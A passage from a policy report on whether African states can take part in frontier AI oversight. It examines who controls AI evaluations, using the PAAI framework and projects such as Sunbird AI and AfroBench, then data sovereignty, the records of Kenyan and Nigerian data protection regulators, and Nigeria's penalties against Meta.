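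The growth of data protection enforcement in some African countries is the closest precedent for learning by doing. Those regulators had legal powers to use and complaints to investigate, so their staff got regular practice. Membership of the network provides neither. A state whose own engineers run tests and work out why a model failed could learn in a similar way, but one that only sends a delegate to meetings probably would not.

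## The view that control matters more than skill

Staff learn from testing models only if someone lets them run the tests. When Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for an international exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute ran them. Supporters of the third view think training more Kenyans would not change this division of labour. Adan and colleagues call the problem a "control gap" and argue that more resources on the same terms would not close it.

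People who hold this view point out that African researchers have already built a language model, speech recognition systems and test sets for dozens of languages. But the companies that develop frontier models decide who may query them and who may examine their internal workings. The United Nations Development Programme also estimated in 2024 that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent had the computing power it needed. Funding usually comes as short-term grants or free credits, and people outside Africa tend to decide which harms a test should cover.

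Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University makes a broader version of the argument, based on research in Kenya. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he criticises what he calls the "skills fix", the belief that training people will end a country's dependence on foreign technology. He argues that Kenya's training programmes bring foreign companies into public institutions and prepare workers for the lower-value parts of the digital economy. But he is writing about a country's place in the world economy. A regulator may need only a few dozen good testers, and training them could be worthwhile even if it left the economy unchanged.

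Outsiders can also shape governments' goals. Nigeria's AI strategy, which Google helped to fund, classes Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia as "Platform Enablers" and "Support Systems". Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* objects that this obscures their status as foreign companies subject to Nigerian law. The AU's strategy likewise groups foreign technology companies with governments as "Development Partners". These labels don't prove that the companies steered either strategy, but they are an odd way to describe businesses that a regulator may have to investigate.

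### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Adan and colleagues developed a framework, PAAI, to work out who controls an evaluation. Its name comes from the four things it examines.

Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority has two levels. A team with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to score and analyse the results. A team with only content authority supplies tasks, data or languages for a framework that someone else controls. A team has infrastructure authority if it controls its resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A charitable grant counts as the team's own resource, while free computing credits from a company give the team only partial control.

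**Access** covers the terms on which a team uses the infrastructure: who is eligible, how long access lasts, whether the team can renew it and what it may publish. It also covers whether the team runs the models itself or works on outputs that others produced. None of the access programmes behind the African projects renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its publication rules.

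**Adequacy** means the test is good enough, both technically and for the place it is meant to describe. A benchmark translated from English can be rigorous and still miss how people in Kampala use a model.

**Independence** depends on the other three. An independent evaluator can choose what to test, publish without approval, probe a model aggressively without losing access, and repeat the work when the next model comes out. Adan and colleagues rate independence as none, minimal, partial or high, and credit as a co-author does not raise the rating.

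The two kinds of authority combine into four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | A Barcelona team tested an ultrasound model on scans from hospitals in five African countries |
| Dependent innovation | An African-led team | Outsiders, or the team uses none | AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages |
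| Constrained independence | An African-led team | The same team, wholly or in part | Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests |
| Execution without design | Others | The body that runs the test | The EU AI Office ran cyber security tests that other institutes had designed |

Execution without design appears only in the international network's joint tests, not in the African projects.

### A grant compared with company credits

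Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a team needs to build usable speech recognition for an African language. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of Whisper, an OpenAI speech model that anyone can download, on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings. They tested each copy on the same 1,000 samples. Whisper's word error rate was 44 percent without this training, 12.5 percent with 50 hours of recordings, and 7.1 percent with the full set.

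According to Adan and colleagues, a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the computing power, and the funder had no say in the design. They put the computing time at about 20 hours, but the training times listed by Akera and colleagues add up to about 86 hours. Even 86 hours is a small amount of computing for a useful result. Sunbird controlled both the design and the infrastructure, so its independence rates as high, limited only by funding.

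*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) tested ten open models and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each closed model cost about $2,500 to test, and a service that hosts open models cost another $1,200. These costs limited which models the team could include. OpenAI and Google both supplied credits. Adan and colleagues rate the team's independence as partial, because the team controlled the design and publication but the companies could end its access.

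The credits do not appear to have softened the findings. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-4o averaged 85 in English but 66 in African languages, and the best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81 to 44. The team later added newer models, including GPT-4.1.

A government could also avoid this dependence on credits cheaply, since the whole bill was about $6,200, but money would not free it from the developer's control over a closed model. Sunbird's independence depended as much on Whisper being free to download as on the grant, and no grant would have given AfroBench the same control over GPT-4o. AfroBench is the more relevant case for frontier oversight because the strongest models are closed.

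### The twelve projects as a group

Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025 and selected twelve from more than 200 sources. They class four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Two of the twelve did not involve running a model. One was a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark, and the other was a review of research on AI in African universities.

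Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached high independence. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages, using volunteers, their own computers and some paid cloud services. The project had no dedicated funding, so a team can be independent on little money if the task is small enough.

None of the twelve projects had documented access to a closed model before its release, or to a closed model's internal workings. Their evidence therefore came too late to influence release decisions. All of them also relied on time-limited resources, which makes it hard to follow a model through updates.

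### Png's paradox of participation

An institution can invite, count and credit people from poorer countries while still making every decision itself. Marie-Therese Png of the Oxford Internet Institute calls this the "paradox of participation", a term from earlier writing on development projects. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) argues that inclusion should redistribute resources and the power to set agendas and make decisions, since participation changes little if these stay where they were.

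TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* similarly describes the role of civil society from the global South at the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris as "largely symbolic". Adan and colleagues find the same pattern in evaluation, where African contributors often supply translations, scans or test questions without controlling how others use them.

The paradox describes a risk, but it is easy to apply too freely because almost any seat without visible influence seems to confirm it. A fairer test is whether a particular budget, priority or decision changed because someone took part. Png rejects the idea that the global South has always been peripheral, and points to its influence on international norms after the Second World War. Png proposes that the global South challenge exclusionary rules, identify harms from experience and build alternatives such as coalitions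 of developing countries.

More control for African governments would not automatically benefit their citizens. Png gives the example of Kenyan rights groups that took their government to court over its digital identity system.

### Foreign clouds and national data

The argument about control also applies to the servers that hold a country's data. iAfrica reports that draft AI policies in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. Png notes that many African countries have no national data centre and keep sensitive data on servers abroad. Africa now has more than 140 data centres, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), but most are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a study that found cloud regions with the specialised chips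 AI needs in only 33 countries worldwide.

A government may share legal control of a data centre on its own soil, because American and Chinese laws can oblige companies from those countries to hand over data wherever they store it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of them, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The figures are rough, because 53 percent of the projects had no identified operator.

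Companies now sell cloud services and data centres on the promise of sovereignty. Huawei offers data centres to African governments on this basis (African Business, *Building AI on African terms*, 2026), and Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in a "European Sovereign Cloud". A provider can also cut off a state customer, as Microsoft did when it decided to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service (*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026). An executive at Altron, which sells local hosting in South Africa, said demand for it had definitely grown (Mawson, *Fear of foreign shutdowns drives local cloud demand*, 2026).

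These are good reasons for a regulator to keep its case files and unpublished test questions on servers it controls. But local servers would do little to help it test a closed frontier model, which runs on computers its developer chooses. They would help more with open models, if evaluators could get time on the servers. In *The grid inside the grid*, Awonusi (2026) argues that African researchers cannot participate meaningfully in AI if they must rent all their computing power abroad, and welcomes the promise of the "AI factory" that Cassava Technologies announced in South Africa in March 2026. Three months earlier, Adan and colleagues had found no documented programme through which Cassava gave AI researchers access.

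In iAfrica's report, Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance rules out total independence from global AI supply chains. Rules that force companies to store data locally can backfire where infrastructure is poor, because they raise costs and favour multinationals that already have compliance staff. TechCabal's *Africa’s AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* calls this the "sovereignty trap". *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a compromise in which states share just enough computing power to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible.

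### What the framework can and cannot prove

Twelve projects are a small sample, and Adan and colleagues chose them from publicly documented projects. They present the result as a pattern, not a statistical finding. They have not yet applied the framework to outside evaluators in rich countries, many of whom also rely on short-term grants and company credits.

A more serious problem is circularity. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure authority and independence is partly built into their definitions, since their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests. They say the cases add the finding that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. But their rating scale seems to guarantee this too. It defines partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can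 withdraw, and a team with only design authority can hardly be more independent than that.

The framework is still a good way to describe who does what. But to show that dependence weakens oversight, researchers would need evidence that dependent evaluators avoid certain models, soften their findings or stop sooner. Some of this would be hard to detect, because a team leaves no record when it doesn't propose a test it expects a company to dislike.

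The third objection is that control itself takes capacity. The Barcelona team ran its ultrasound study on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware did not keep the African hospitals from doing the analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute the hospitals' limited role to a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. Skill can also be out of a government's reach. AfroBench has seven authors, all of whom list a Canadian or British university, though several also belong to African research groups. Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, found that the AU treats missing capacity as a reason to act, but warned that ambition without institutions to fund and enforce it can end in confusion.

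### If a state received full model access tomorrow

Suppose a developer gave an African government lasting access to its best model, including the internal workings, and let it publish what it found. People who stress control would expect local experts to start choosing their own tests within months and to find failures that the developer had missed. They would also say that the state needs computing power it controls. People who want basic regulation first would expect the access to go largely unused, or foreign contractors to do the work. Supporters of early participation would expect the first round of tests to be poor and the third to be much better.

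Open models already allow a partial version of this experiment, because anyone with the computers to run them has access to their internal workings. African-led teams have used open models to measure performance across many languages, which supports the view that skill is available. But Adan and colleagues describe only one of the twelve projects as analysing models' internal workings, and that project came from Georgia Tech and Google Research, with no author from an African institution. Access alone would probably not be enough for that kind of testing.

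## How data protection laws became working regulators

Cabo Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001, and Tunisia and Burkina Faso followed in 2004. Most African countries have since passed their own. An office that investigates companies, collects evidence and enforces its orders is a better sign that a state could help oversee frontier AI than a law alone, and some African governments have now had several years to build such an office.

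Juma and Faturoti (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, counted comprehensive data protection laws in 36 of the AU's 55 member states in January 2024. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, counted 38 at the end of March that year. Timing explains at least part of the difference, because Juma and Faturoti list Malawi as having a draft bill, while Raji and colleagues include its finished law in their sample. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) put the total at about 45 after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law on 15 January 2026, which implies about 44 in December 2025. Tech Hive Advisory expected progress during 2026 in Liberia, Libya, Mozambique, Namibia, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Sudan.

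African governments' motives for adopting data protection laws changed over time. According to Juma and Faturoti, the early adopters, particularly former French colonies, acted largely on directives from the former colonial power. Later governments had their own digital economies to regulate and wanted to trade with other countries. A third of the laws in force in January 2024 were less than five years old.

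Counts of the authorities that enforce these laws vary more, because people count different things. All 20 laws that Raji and colleagues studied require a dedicated authority, but Lesotho, whose law is among them, has never appointed its commission. In some other countries, such as Côte d'Ivoire and Eswatini, the telecoms regulator serves as the data protection authority, so a count of separate institutions would leave them out. Tech Hive Advisory lists Mozambique among the countries still waiting for a data protection law, but also reports that its data protection authority has launched a website where citizens can report breaches.

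A count of African data protection authorities can include every authority that a law requires, only those with appointed leaders, or only those that have investigated someone. The last count would be the smallest and the most useful for judging whether a state could take on AI oversight.

### From an act to an office

The gap between passing a law and appointing someone to enforce it ranges from one year to more than a decade.

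| State | Law passed | Leaders appointed | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | 1 year | The president nominated a commissioner and parliament approved her |
| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | 3 years | Parliament chose the members and the president appointed them |
| Republic of Congo | October 2019 | December 2025 | 6 years | A government decree named the commission's leaders |
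| Lesotho | 2011 | None so far | 15 years and counting | Nothing yet |

In the three states where the delay ended, it ended when the government signed a commissioner's appointment. Appointing a commissioner costs very little and requires no technical skill, so a shortage of capacity can't explain most of the delay. A lack of political will is a likelier explanation, though governments rarely say why they have left a post empty. Proposals to train African regulators don't address this problem, because a government that doesn't want a regulator can choose not to appoint one.

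A regulator can also take years to begin enforcing the law after its members are appointed. South Africa's Information Regulator had members from December 2016, but the government did not bring most of the act into force until July 2020, and it then gave organisations another year to comply. The regulator issued its first fine in July 2023, almost ten years after parliament passed the law. Egypt passed its law in 2020, but its authority did not publish guidelines on basics such as consent until early 2026.

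Kenya moved faster, although its regulator started with few staff and little money. *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) began with fewer than ten employees, many on loan from other agencies, in rooms that the Communications Authority provided. The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget* puts its first allocation at 11 million Kenyan shillings (KSh), roughly $100,000, which the chair of the Senate's technology committee called insufficient. Immaculate Kassait, the first commissioner, told allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that some institutions answered her early letters by asking "Who are you?" The office issued its first fine in December 2022, two years after she started.

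Kenya's data protection office handled complaints while it was still adding staff, though it needed a government that kept raising its budget. This is a hopeful precedent for the thinly staffed authority that Chowdhury and Das expect in Bangladesh.

### Kenya and Nigeria compared

Nigeria, by contrast, had a data protection regulator before it had a data protection act. Juma and Faturoti compare the two countries in detail, using statutes, official reports and published cases.

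| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of parliament from 2019 | Rules issued by the national IT agency, then an act of parliament in 2023 |
| Head of the authority | The president nominates a candidate after an open competition, and parliament must approve | The president appoints a commissioner, who answers to a governing council |
| Ministerial power | The minister can issue directives to the authority | The same |
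| Funding | A government budget that parliament approves | Money from other sectoral regulators |
| Complaints | 90 days to resolve a complaint | 45 days to announce a decision after a "pre-action conference", but no deadline for holding the conference |
| Action on digital lenders by the authority | Audits of 40 lenders, at least three fines and five enforcement notices | More than 400 reported cases, with few published details |

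The legal basis made the earliest difference. Until 2023, Nigeria's regulator enforced rules that the IT agency had issued under its own general powers, and powerful organisations disputed whether those rules bound them. The 2023 act settled that question and set up the Nigeria Data Protection Commission as an independent body.

Juma and Faturoti consider Kenya's authority much more independent than Nigeria's commission. They worry that the regulators that fund the commission could influence it, and that its commissioner is subordinate to the council and serves only as the council's secretary. They would make the commissioner chair of the council, with the power to overrule the other members.

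Kenya's appointment process has since worked a second time. The commissioner serves a single six-year term, so the president cannot punish her by denying reappointment. When Kassait's term ended in November 2026, the Public Service Commission had received 152 applications and interviewed 13 candidates, according to allAfrica. President Ruto nominated Lydia Sitienei, a senior lawyer at the Communications Authority, and Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026) reported parliament's approval on 2 December. The handover took weeks, whereas some African states have left the equivalent post empty for years.

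The two countries' regulators differ less in their funding than Juma and Faturoti suggest. They write that Kenya's National Assembly funds the office directly, but the office's accounts show that its grant comes through the government department for information technology. The office complains in the same document that late transfers disrupted its spending. A ministry that handles a great deal of personal data can therefore delay the budget of the body that regulates it. Both countries' laws also let a minister issue directives that the authority must follow, which Juma and Faturoti call a critical limitation.

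Digital lenders have been the main domestic test for these regulators. These companies lend small sums through phone apps, and some read a borrower's contact list and then harass friends and relatives when a payment is late. In Kenya, the office received over 1,000 complaints in the period that Juma and Faturoti describe and formally admitted 555, of which 54 percent concerned digital lending. In one Nigerian case, a lender threatened to embarrass a man who had defaulted, got into his phone and sent out confidential information about him. When the commission called it to a conference, the company denied being a lender or having any connection with the phone numbers involved. Juma and Faturoti do not report how the case ended.

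Juma and Faturoti also report that Kenya approved at least 32 of more than 400 applicants for digital lending licenses, and that Nigeria had approved 203 lenders by the end of 2023 and removed 47 from its list. They credit Kenya's figure to the data protection office, but the Central Bank of Kenya licenses digital lenders. In Nigeria, the competition and consumer protection commission approves them. Removing a lender from the list can end its legal business, which a data protection fine in either country is unlikely to do, so the lending cases support Cenfri's proposal to use sectoral regulators.

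A May 2025 paper concludes that, overall, Kenya has made measurable progress while Nigeria is still dealing with foundational problems. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but Kenya's data protection office was then four and a half years old and Nigeria's commission was not yet two. Nigeria's law is also clearly better on one important point, the size of the fines it allows.

### What a fine can cost

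Kenya's commissioner can fine a company up to KSh 5 million or 1 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Nigeria's commission can fine an organisation that it classes as a data controller "of major importance" up to 10 million naira (₦) or 2 percent of its annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover or revenue T, the two ceilings are:

- Kenya: the smaller of 5,000,000 and 0.01 × T
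- Nigeria: the larger of 10,000,000 and 0.02 × T

By coincidence, both formulas switch at a turnover of 500 million in local currency. A Kenyan company's maximum fine rises with turnover up to that point and then stays flat, while a Nigerian company's is flat up to that point and then rises with turnover.

| Annual turnover, in local currency | Kenya's maximum fine | Share of turnover | Nigeria's maximum fine | Share of revenue |
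|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | KSh 200,000 | 1% | ₦10 million | 50% |
| 500 million | KSh 5 million | 1% | ₦10 million | 2% |
| 100 billion | KSh 5 million | 0.005% | ₦2 billion | 2% |

A naira is worth less than a tenth of a shilling, so the percentages compare the fines better than the amounts do. A Nigerian company the size of the one in the first row would usually fall into a lower category, for which Juma and Faturoti report a fine of ₦2 million. That would still be 10 percent of its revenue, which could force a small business to close.

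Kenya's rule has the opposite fault. The largest company in the table could pay the maximum fine every working day for a year and lose little more than 1 percent of its turnover. Juma and Faturoti warn that such a company may treat fines as an operating cost. They suggest that the KSh 5 million cap may have been meant to protect small businesses, but the 1 percent limit already does that, and the cap helps only companies with turnover above KSh 500 million. They recommend categories like Nigeria's and a daily fine for continuing violations.

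It is also unclear how strictly Kenya applies the turnover limit. ODPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) lists a fine of KSh 4.5 million on a school in September 2023. If the ceiling was 1 percent of turnover, the school must have taken in at least KSh 450 million (about $3 million) in a year, which is a lot for a school. Perhaps it was unusually large, or the office was punishing several violations at once. Juma and Faturoti note that the law doesn't specify how to assess turnover, and a company with good lawyers could exploit that.

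### What Kenya spends on enforcement

The office's budget for the year to June 2025 was KSh 860.3 million (about $6.7 million), 78 times its first allocation. The budget figure comes from the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), which contains the data protection office's annual report and accounts. The auditor-general approved the accounts without reservation but gave no opinion on the office's description of its own performance, so the spending figures are more reliable than the case statistics.

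The government supplied KSh 810.3 million, or 94 percent of the budget. The accounts list the rest as "Levies, Fines, and penalties", but nearly all of it came from the fees that organisations pay to register as handlers of personal data. The office received only KSh 754,454 in fines and penalties that year, or less than $6,000. Juma and Faturoti call fines a key source of funding for both countries' authorities, but the accounts show that this is wrong for Kenya. The office's low income from fines is probably good for the public, since an office that relied on fines would have a reason to pursue the cases that raised money most easily. But it also means that the office can't grow by enforcing more, and depends on the government for nearly all its funding.

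The office had roughly 100 employees, judging by its annual report, which gives no total but records that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 percent of the workforce. It hired 12 people that year and spent KSh 204.8 million on all its employees, or about KSh 2 million ($16,000) each. It lists staff retention as a major risk because industry also wants data protection experts. Cenfri reported the same problem at South Africa's Information Regulator, and an African AI institute should expect it too.

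For comparison, Ireland's regulator had 280 staff and spent €29.4 million a year when it asked for another €10 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). Its spending was about five times the Kenyan budget, in a country with a tenth of Kenya's population. This overstates the gap somewhat, because Ireland's regulator supervises many of the largest American technology companies on behalf of the whole European Union.

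Kenya's office spent KSh 149.3 million on advertising, printing and public awareness campaigns, and KSh 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement, not counting salaries. Awareness campaigns make sense where few people know they have data protection rights, because most investigations begin with a complaint. But an office that had to examine AI systems would need a very different budget.

The 2025 to 2029 plan of Kenya's data protection regulator, the ODPC, would cost KSh 12.64 billion, of which KSh 3.675 billion is unfunded, according to Gichana (2025), in *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy*. The plan would raise the number of regional offices from seven to 13. Muriuki (2025), in *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan*, reports that it also provides for "sandboxes" in which companies could test new technologies,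 including AI, under the regulator's supervision.

The plan is harder to fund than its stated gap of 29 percent suggests. Even the part it treats as funded averages almost KSh 1.8 billion a year, more than twice the 2024/25 budget. The government's grant had also fallen by 5 percent from the year before. The office hopes to fill the gap with higher service fees, partnerships and other revenue of its own, but its registration fees came to only about KSh 57 million. Unless parliament provides much more money, Kenya will have to scale back the plan.

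Kenya has one of the better-resourced regulators. Lesotho, a much poorer country, has no data protection commission. Eswatini, which has little more than a million people, saves money by having its telecoms regulator handle data protection with its existing staff and offices. This arrangement may suit many small states better than a separate office, but data protection is then only as independent as the telecoms regulator.

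### Enforcement in other countries

Tech Hive Advisory's *The Year of the Teeth* (2025) describes 2025 as the year Africa's data protection laws "grew teeth", with regulators deciding disputes, imposing fines and securing convictions. Uganda obtained the first criminal conviction under its data protection law. All 20 laws that Raji and colleagues studied provide for criminal penalties and fines, 17 allow administrative sanctions such as orders to stop using data, and 13 let individuals sue. Prosecution is a stronger threat than a small fine, because a company can pass the fine on to its customers, while a convicted director personally bears the criminal record. But prosecution depends on prosecutors and courts taking the case, and a single conviction doesn't yet show that they will do so regularly.

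The fines have mostly been modest. In 2023 Angola's authority fined the telecoms company Africell $150,000 for processing data without prior authorisation. Juma and Faturoti put Kenya's total for the same year at about $124,700, although its authority had issued more decisions than any other. Nigerian banks and other institutions paid or owed more than ₦350 million. Raji and colleagues note that African fines have averaged less than $1 million, apart from a $220 million Nigerian fine on Meta, which was a different kind of case.

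By early 2026 several authorities had begun to check whole groups of organisations without waiting for complaints:

- Nigeria's commission gave universities and other tertiary institutions 21 days to prove that they complied with the law.
- South Africa's regulator ordered selected organisations to submit a detailed compliance report within 14 days and warned that inspections might follow.
- Eswatini's authority told organisations to map the personal data they hold and submit the result by 31 March.
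- Tanzania's communications minister ordered organisations to register by 8 April and told the authority to prepare audits for after the deadline.

These exercises use a regulator's time well, because each organisation has to do the first part of the work itself. They also show how much the institutions differ. In Tanzania, a minister issued the order and told the regulator what to do next. This would be worrying if the regulator had to investigate that minister's department.

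Kenya's authority made more than 110 decisions in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Recent cases include a school that used pupils' data commercially without consent, another that published a child's exam results in a national newspaper, and a hospital that processed personal data unlawfully. Some earlier cases involved companies that posted people's photographs online. In December 2022, the authority issued its first fine, KSh 5 million, to the Kenyan arm of the phone maker Oppo, which had used a person's photo on Instagram without consent and then ignored an enforcement notice.

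The main question in most of these cases is whether someone agreed to a particular use of their data, which an investigator can often settle with a screenshot and a few letters. The cases give regulators useful practice in handling evidence and hearing both sides, but few required anyone to examine how a complex technical system worked.

### When the government breaks the law

All 20 laws in Raji and colleagues' study apply to public bodies as well as companies. A regulator best shows its independence by acting against its own government, and there are a few examples. In July 2023 South Africa's Information Regulator fined the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development 5 million rand ($279,000) after it failed to comply with an enforcement notice. This was the regulator's only fine that year. The following month Eswatini's authority fined a public fund that compensates road accident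 victims 150,000 emalangeni (about $8,000).

Fining a ministry is a weak penalty because taxpayers cover the fine and the money stays within the state. The fine is still valuable because it comes with a public finding that a government department broke the law. South Africa's decision to fine its justice department was also bold, because that department is responsible for much of the country's legal system. However, neither case involved surveillance, where citizens have the most to fear from a government.

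Data protection laws often protect the government. Kenya and Nigeria both exempt data processing for national security, law enforcement and public safety, so even a regulator with skilled staff can't investigate it. Juma and Faturoti accept that a state needs some such exemptions, since Kenya faces al-Shabaab across the Somali border and Nigeria faces an insurgency in its north-east. But they object that nobody outside the security services can see how governments use the exemptions, which means they can also cover spying on opposition politicians and activists before an election.

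Kenya's data protection office does examine ordinary government departments. In the year to June 2025, 31 of its 46 audits and inspections were of public bodies. It missed its target for private companies, partly because some could not afford the accredited outside auditors they had to pay for. A Kenyan court has ruled that the office may decide complaints and impose fines but may not rule on violations of the constitution, so anyone who challenges state surveillance on constitutional grounds has to go to court.

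Opinions differ on how free the office is from political pressure. Juma and Faturoti describe its autonomy as relatively high, although they mention pressure from a government that wants foreign investment. Gichana, who writes about the office's strategic plan, lists political interference first among its difficulties, along with conflicting foreign policy interests and low public trust in its independence. The office's annual report lists promoting its independence as a future task. Juma and Faturoti rely mainly on the legal rules on appointments and funding, which are little help in judging informal pressure from ministers. Gichana gives no example of interference, so its extent remains uncertain.

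If a government created an AI regulator with the same exemptions, the regulator would have no right to examine AI systems used by the police, army and intelligence services. Its remit would then exclude the danger that Abungu and colleagues fear, which is that rulers will use AI to entrench themselves.

### Cases closed and conduct changed

By 31 May 2025 Kenya's office had received 7,611 complaints and resolved 7,497, according to its awards entry. The office advertises this resolution rate of over 98 percent. In the same entry, it reported 247 formal decisions and 52 settlements through mediation or similar methods, which together make up about 4 percent of the resolved complaints. It did not explain there what happened to the others. Kassait has said that staff first check whether a complaint falls within the office's powers, so "resolved" probably includes many that they turned away.

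The later figures show where the office has put its effort:

| Action, total since 2020 | 31 May 2025 | January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decisions | 247 | 357 | 110 |
| Enforcement notices | 112 | 134 | 22 |
| Fines | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Compensation orders | 134 | 184 | 50 |

The January totals come from allAfrica. In about eight months the office ordered 50 organisations or individuals to compensate the people they had wronged, but issued only one more fine. Compensation gives victims a reason to complain that a fine paid to the state does not. If many people bring claims over the same practice, it may also deter large companies better than a fine with a low cap. The totals count only orders, so they don't show whether the victims received their money.

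The office's published statistics are inconsistent. The text of its annual report gives seven fines and 53 enforcement notices for the year to June 2025, while a table in the same report gives 20 and 16. The table's 20 fines can't be right for one year, because by January 2026 the office had issued only 20 since its foundation. The report also says in one place that the office was involved in no court cases that year, and in another that its lawyers dealt with 89 litigation matters. These look like clerical errors, but an authority that investigated AI incidents would need better records, because other governments might act on them.

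The office also cannot fail some of its performance targets. Its target for enforcement notices was to issue "100 percent" of them, so it reported success after issuing 16 and could have done the same after issuing two. A target like this measures whether staff finished their paperwork, not whether organisations now treat personal data more carefully.

Evidence of changed conduct is much harder to find. Wakoba reports that registrations passed 15,000 by early 2026, which shows that thousands of organisations know the office exists and will pay its fee. The clearest result is that Worldcoin's developer deleted the eye scans it had collected from Kenyans after a court order that the office supervised. In Nigeria, the 47 delisted lenders lost their legal right to operate, though an app can reappear under a new name.

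One Kenyan case points the other way. Juma and Faturoti describe a fine of KSh 2,975,000 on the lender Mulla Pride. They say it followed complaints from six people, made between 29 September and 7 November 2023, about a barrage of calls and messages over other people's loans. But the office's awards entry dates a fine of the same amount on a digital lender to September 2023, before most of those complaints arrived. Juma and Faturoti may have merged two episodes. If so, the lender was still harassing people days after it was fined, as they predict will happen when fines are too low.

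It is also unclear whether the organisations paid their fines. There are seven fines in the annual report's text, and the office received KSh 754,454. Even if all of that money came from those seven cases, it would average about KSh 108,000 per case. Either the fines were very small or most of the organisations had not yet paid. Some may have appealed.

A rise in complaints, which Wakoba says totalled 9,061 by early 2026, is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that companies are behaving worse, or that awareness campaigns worked and people trust the office enough to write to it. To tell these apart, researchers would need surveys of how organisations handle data before and after enforcement, repeat audits of those the office has punished, and a comparison with similar organisations it left alone. The enforcement totals from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa provide none of this. Kassait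 says that her office considered repeat offences when it set fines, so it should already hold records that show how often organisations reoffend. Publishing these records would take little effort, and they would measure the office's work better than the number of cases it closes.

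## Whether African regulators can bind foreign technology companies

An African regulator can't easily send an inspector to a frontier AI developer, as it could to a local school or hospital, because all frontier developers are based outside Africa. The closest precedents are Nigeria's cases against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Kenya's case against the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin.

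### The $220 million penalty

Nigeria's largest case came from its Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which investigated Meta and WhatsApp jointly with the country's data protection regulator. The FCCPC (2025) says the investigation started in 2020 and lasted 38 months, but a 2020 start would be more than 38 months before the commission issued its order on 19 July 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upholded FCCPC's ruling against Meta and WhatsApp* (2025) dates the commission's announcement to 15 May 2021, 38 months before the order.

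Meta cooperated for much of that time. According to JURIST (2024), it answered summonses and requests for documents, and met the commission as late as April 2024. But the commission found that Meta had failed to submit required data protection audits for two years. It also found that Meta shared Nigerians' data without authorisation, denied them control over it, and gave them less protection than it gave Europeans. According to the law firm Templars (2024), the $220 million penalty was based on competition and consumer protection regulations from 2020.

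Meta and WhatsApp appealed to a specialist tribunal on 22 grounds, according to 21st Century Chronicle (2025). In April 2025 the tribunal upheld the penalty, added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation and set aside one of the commission's orders because it had no legal basis. It gave Meta 60 days to pay. News Central's *Tribunal Upholds $220 Million Fine Against Meta and WhatsApp in Nigeria* (2025) reports that Meta also had to return to its 2016 data-sharing rules and stop linking WhatsApp data to Facebook without explicit consent.

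Meta responded that it might reconsider operating in Nigeria, according to MFWA's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’* (2025). The commission called this "a calculated move aimed at inducing negative public reaction". Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) found that Meta's services were still running two months after the payment deadline, and neither side would say whether Meta had paid. In September 2026 Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the commission, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). Meta had probably not paid in full by then, since it would otherwise have had little to negotiate.

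### The penalty that Nigeria gave up

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) opened a separate case against Meta in September 2023 under that year's data protection act. It spent 17 months investigating, mainly looking at how Meta uses personal data to target advertising. In February 2025 it ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, obtain express consent for targeted advertising, stop collecting data about people who don't use its services, and stop sending data abroad without approval.

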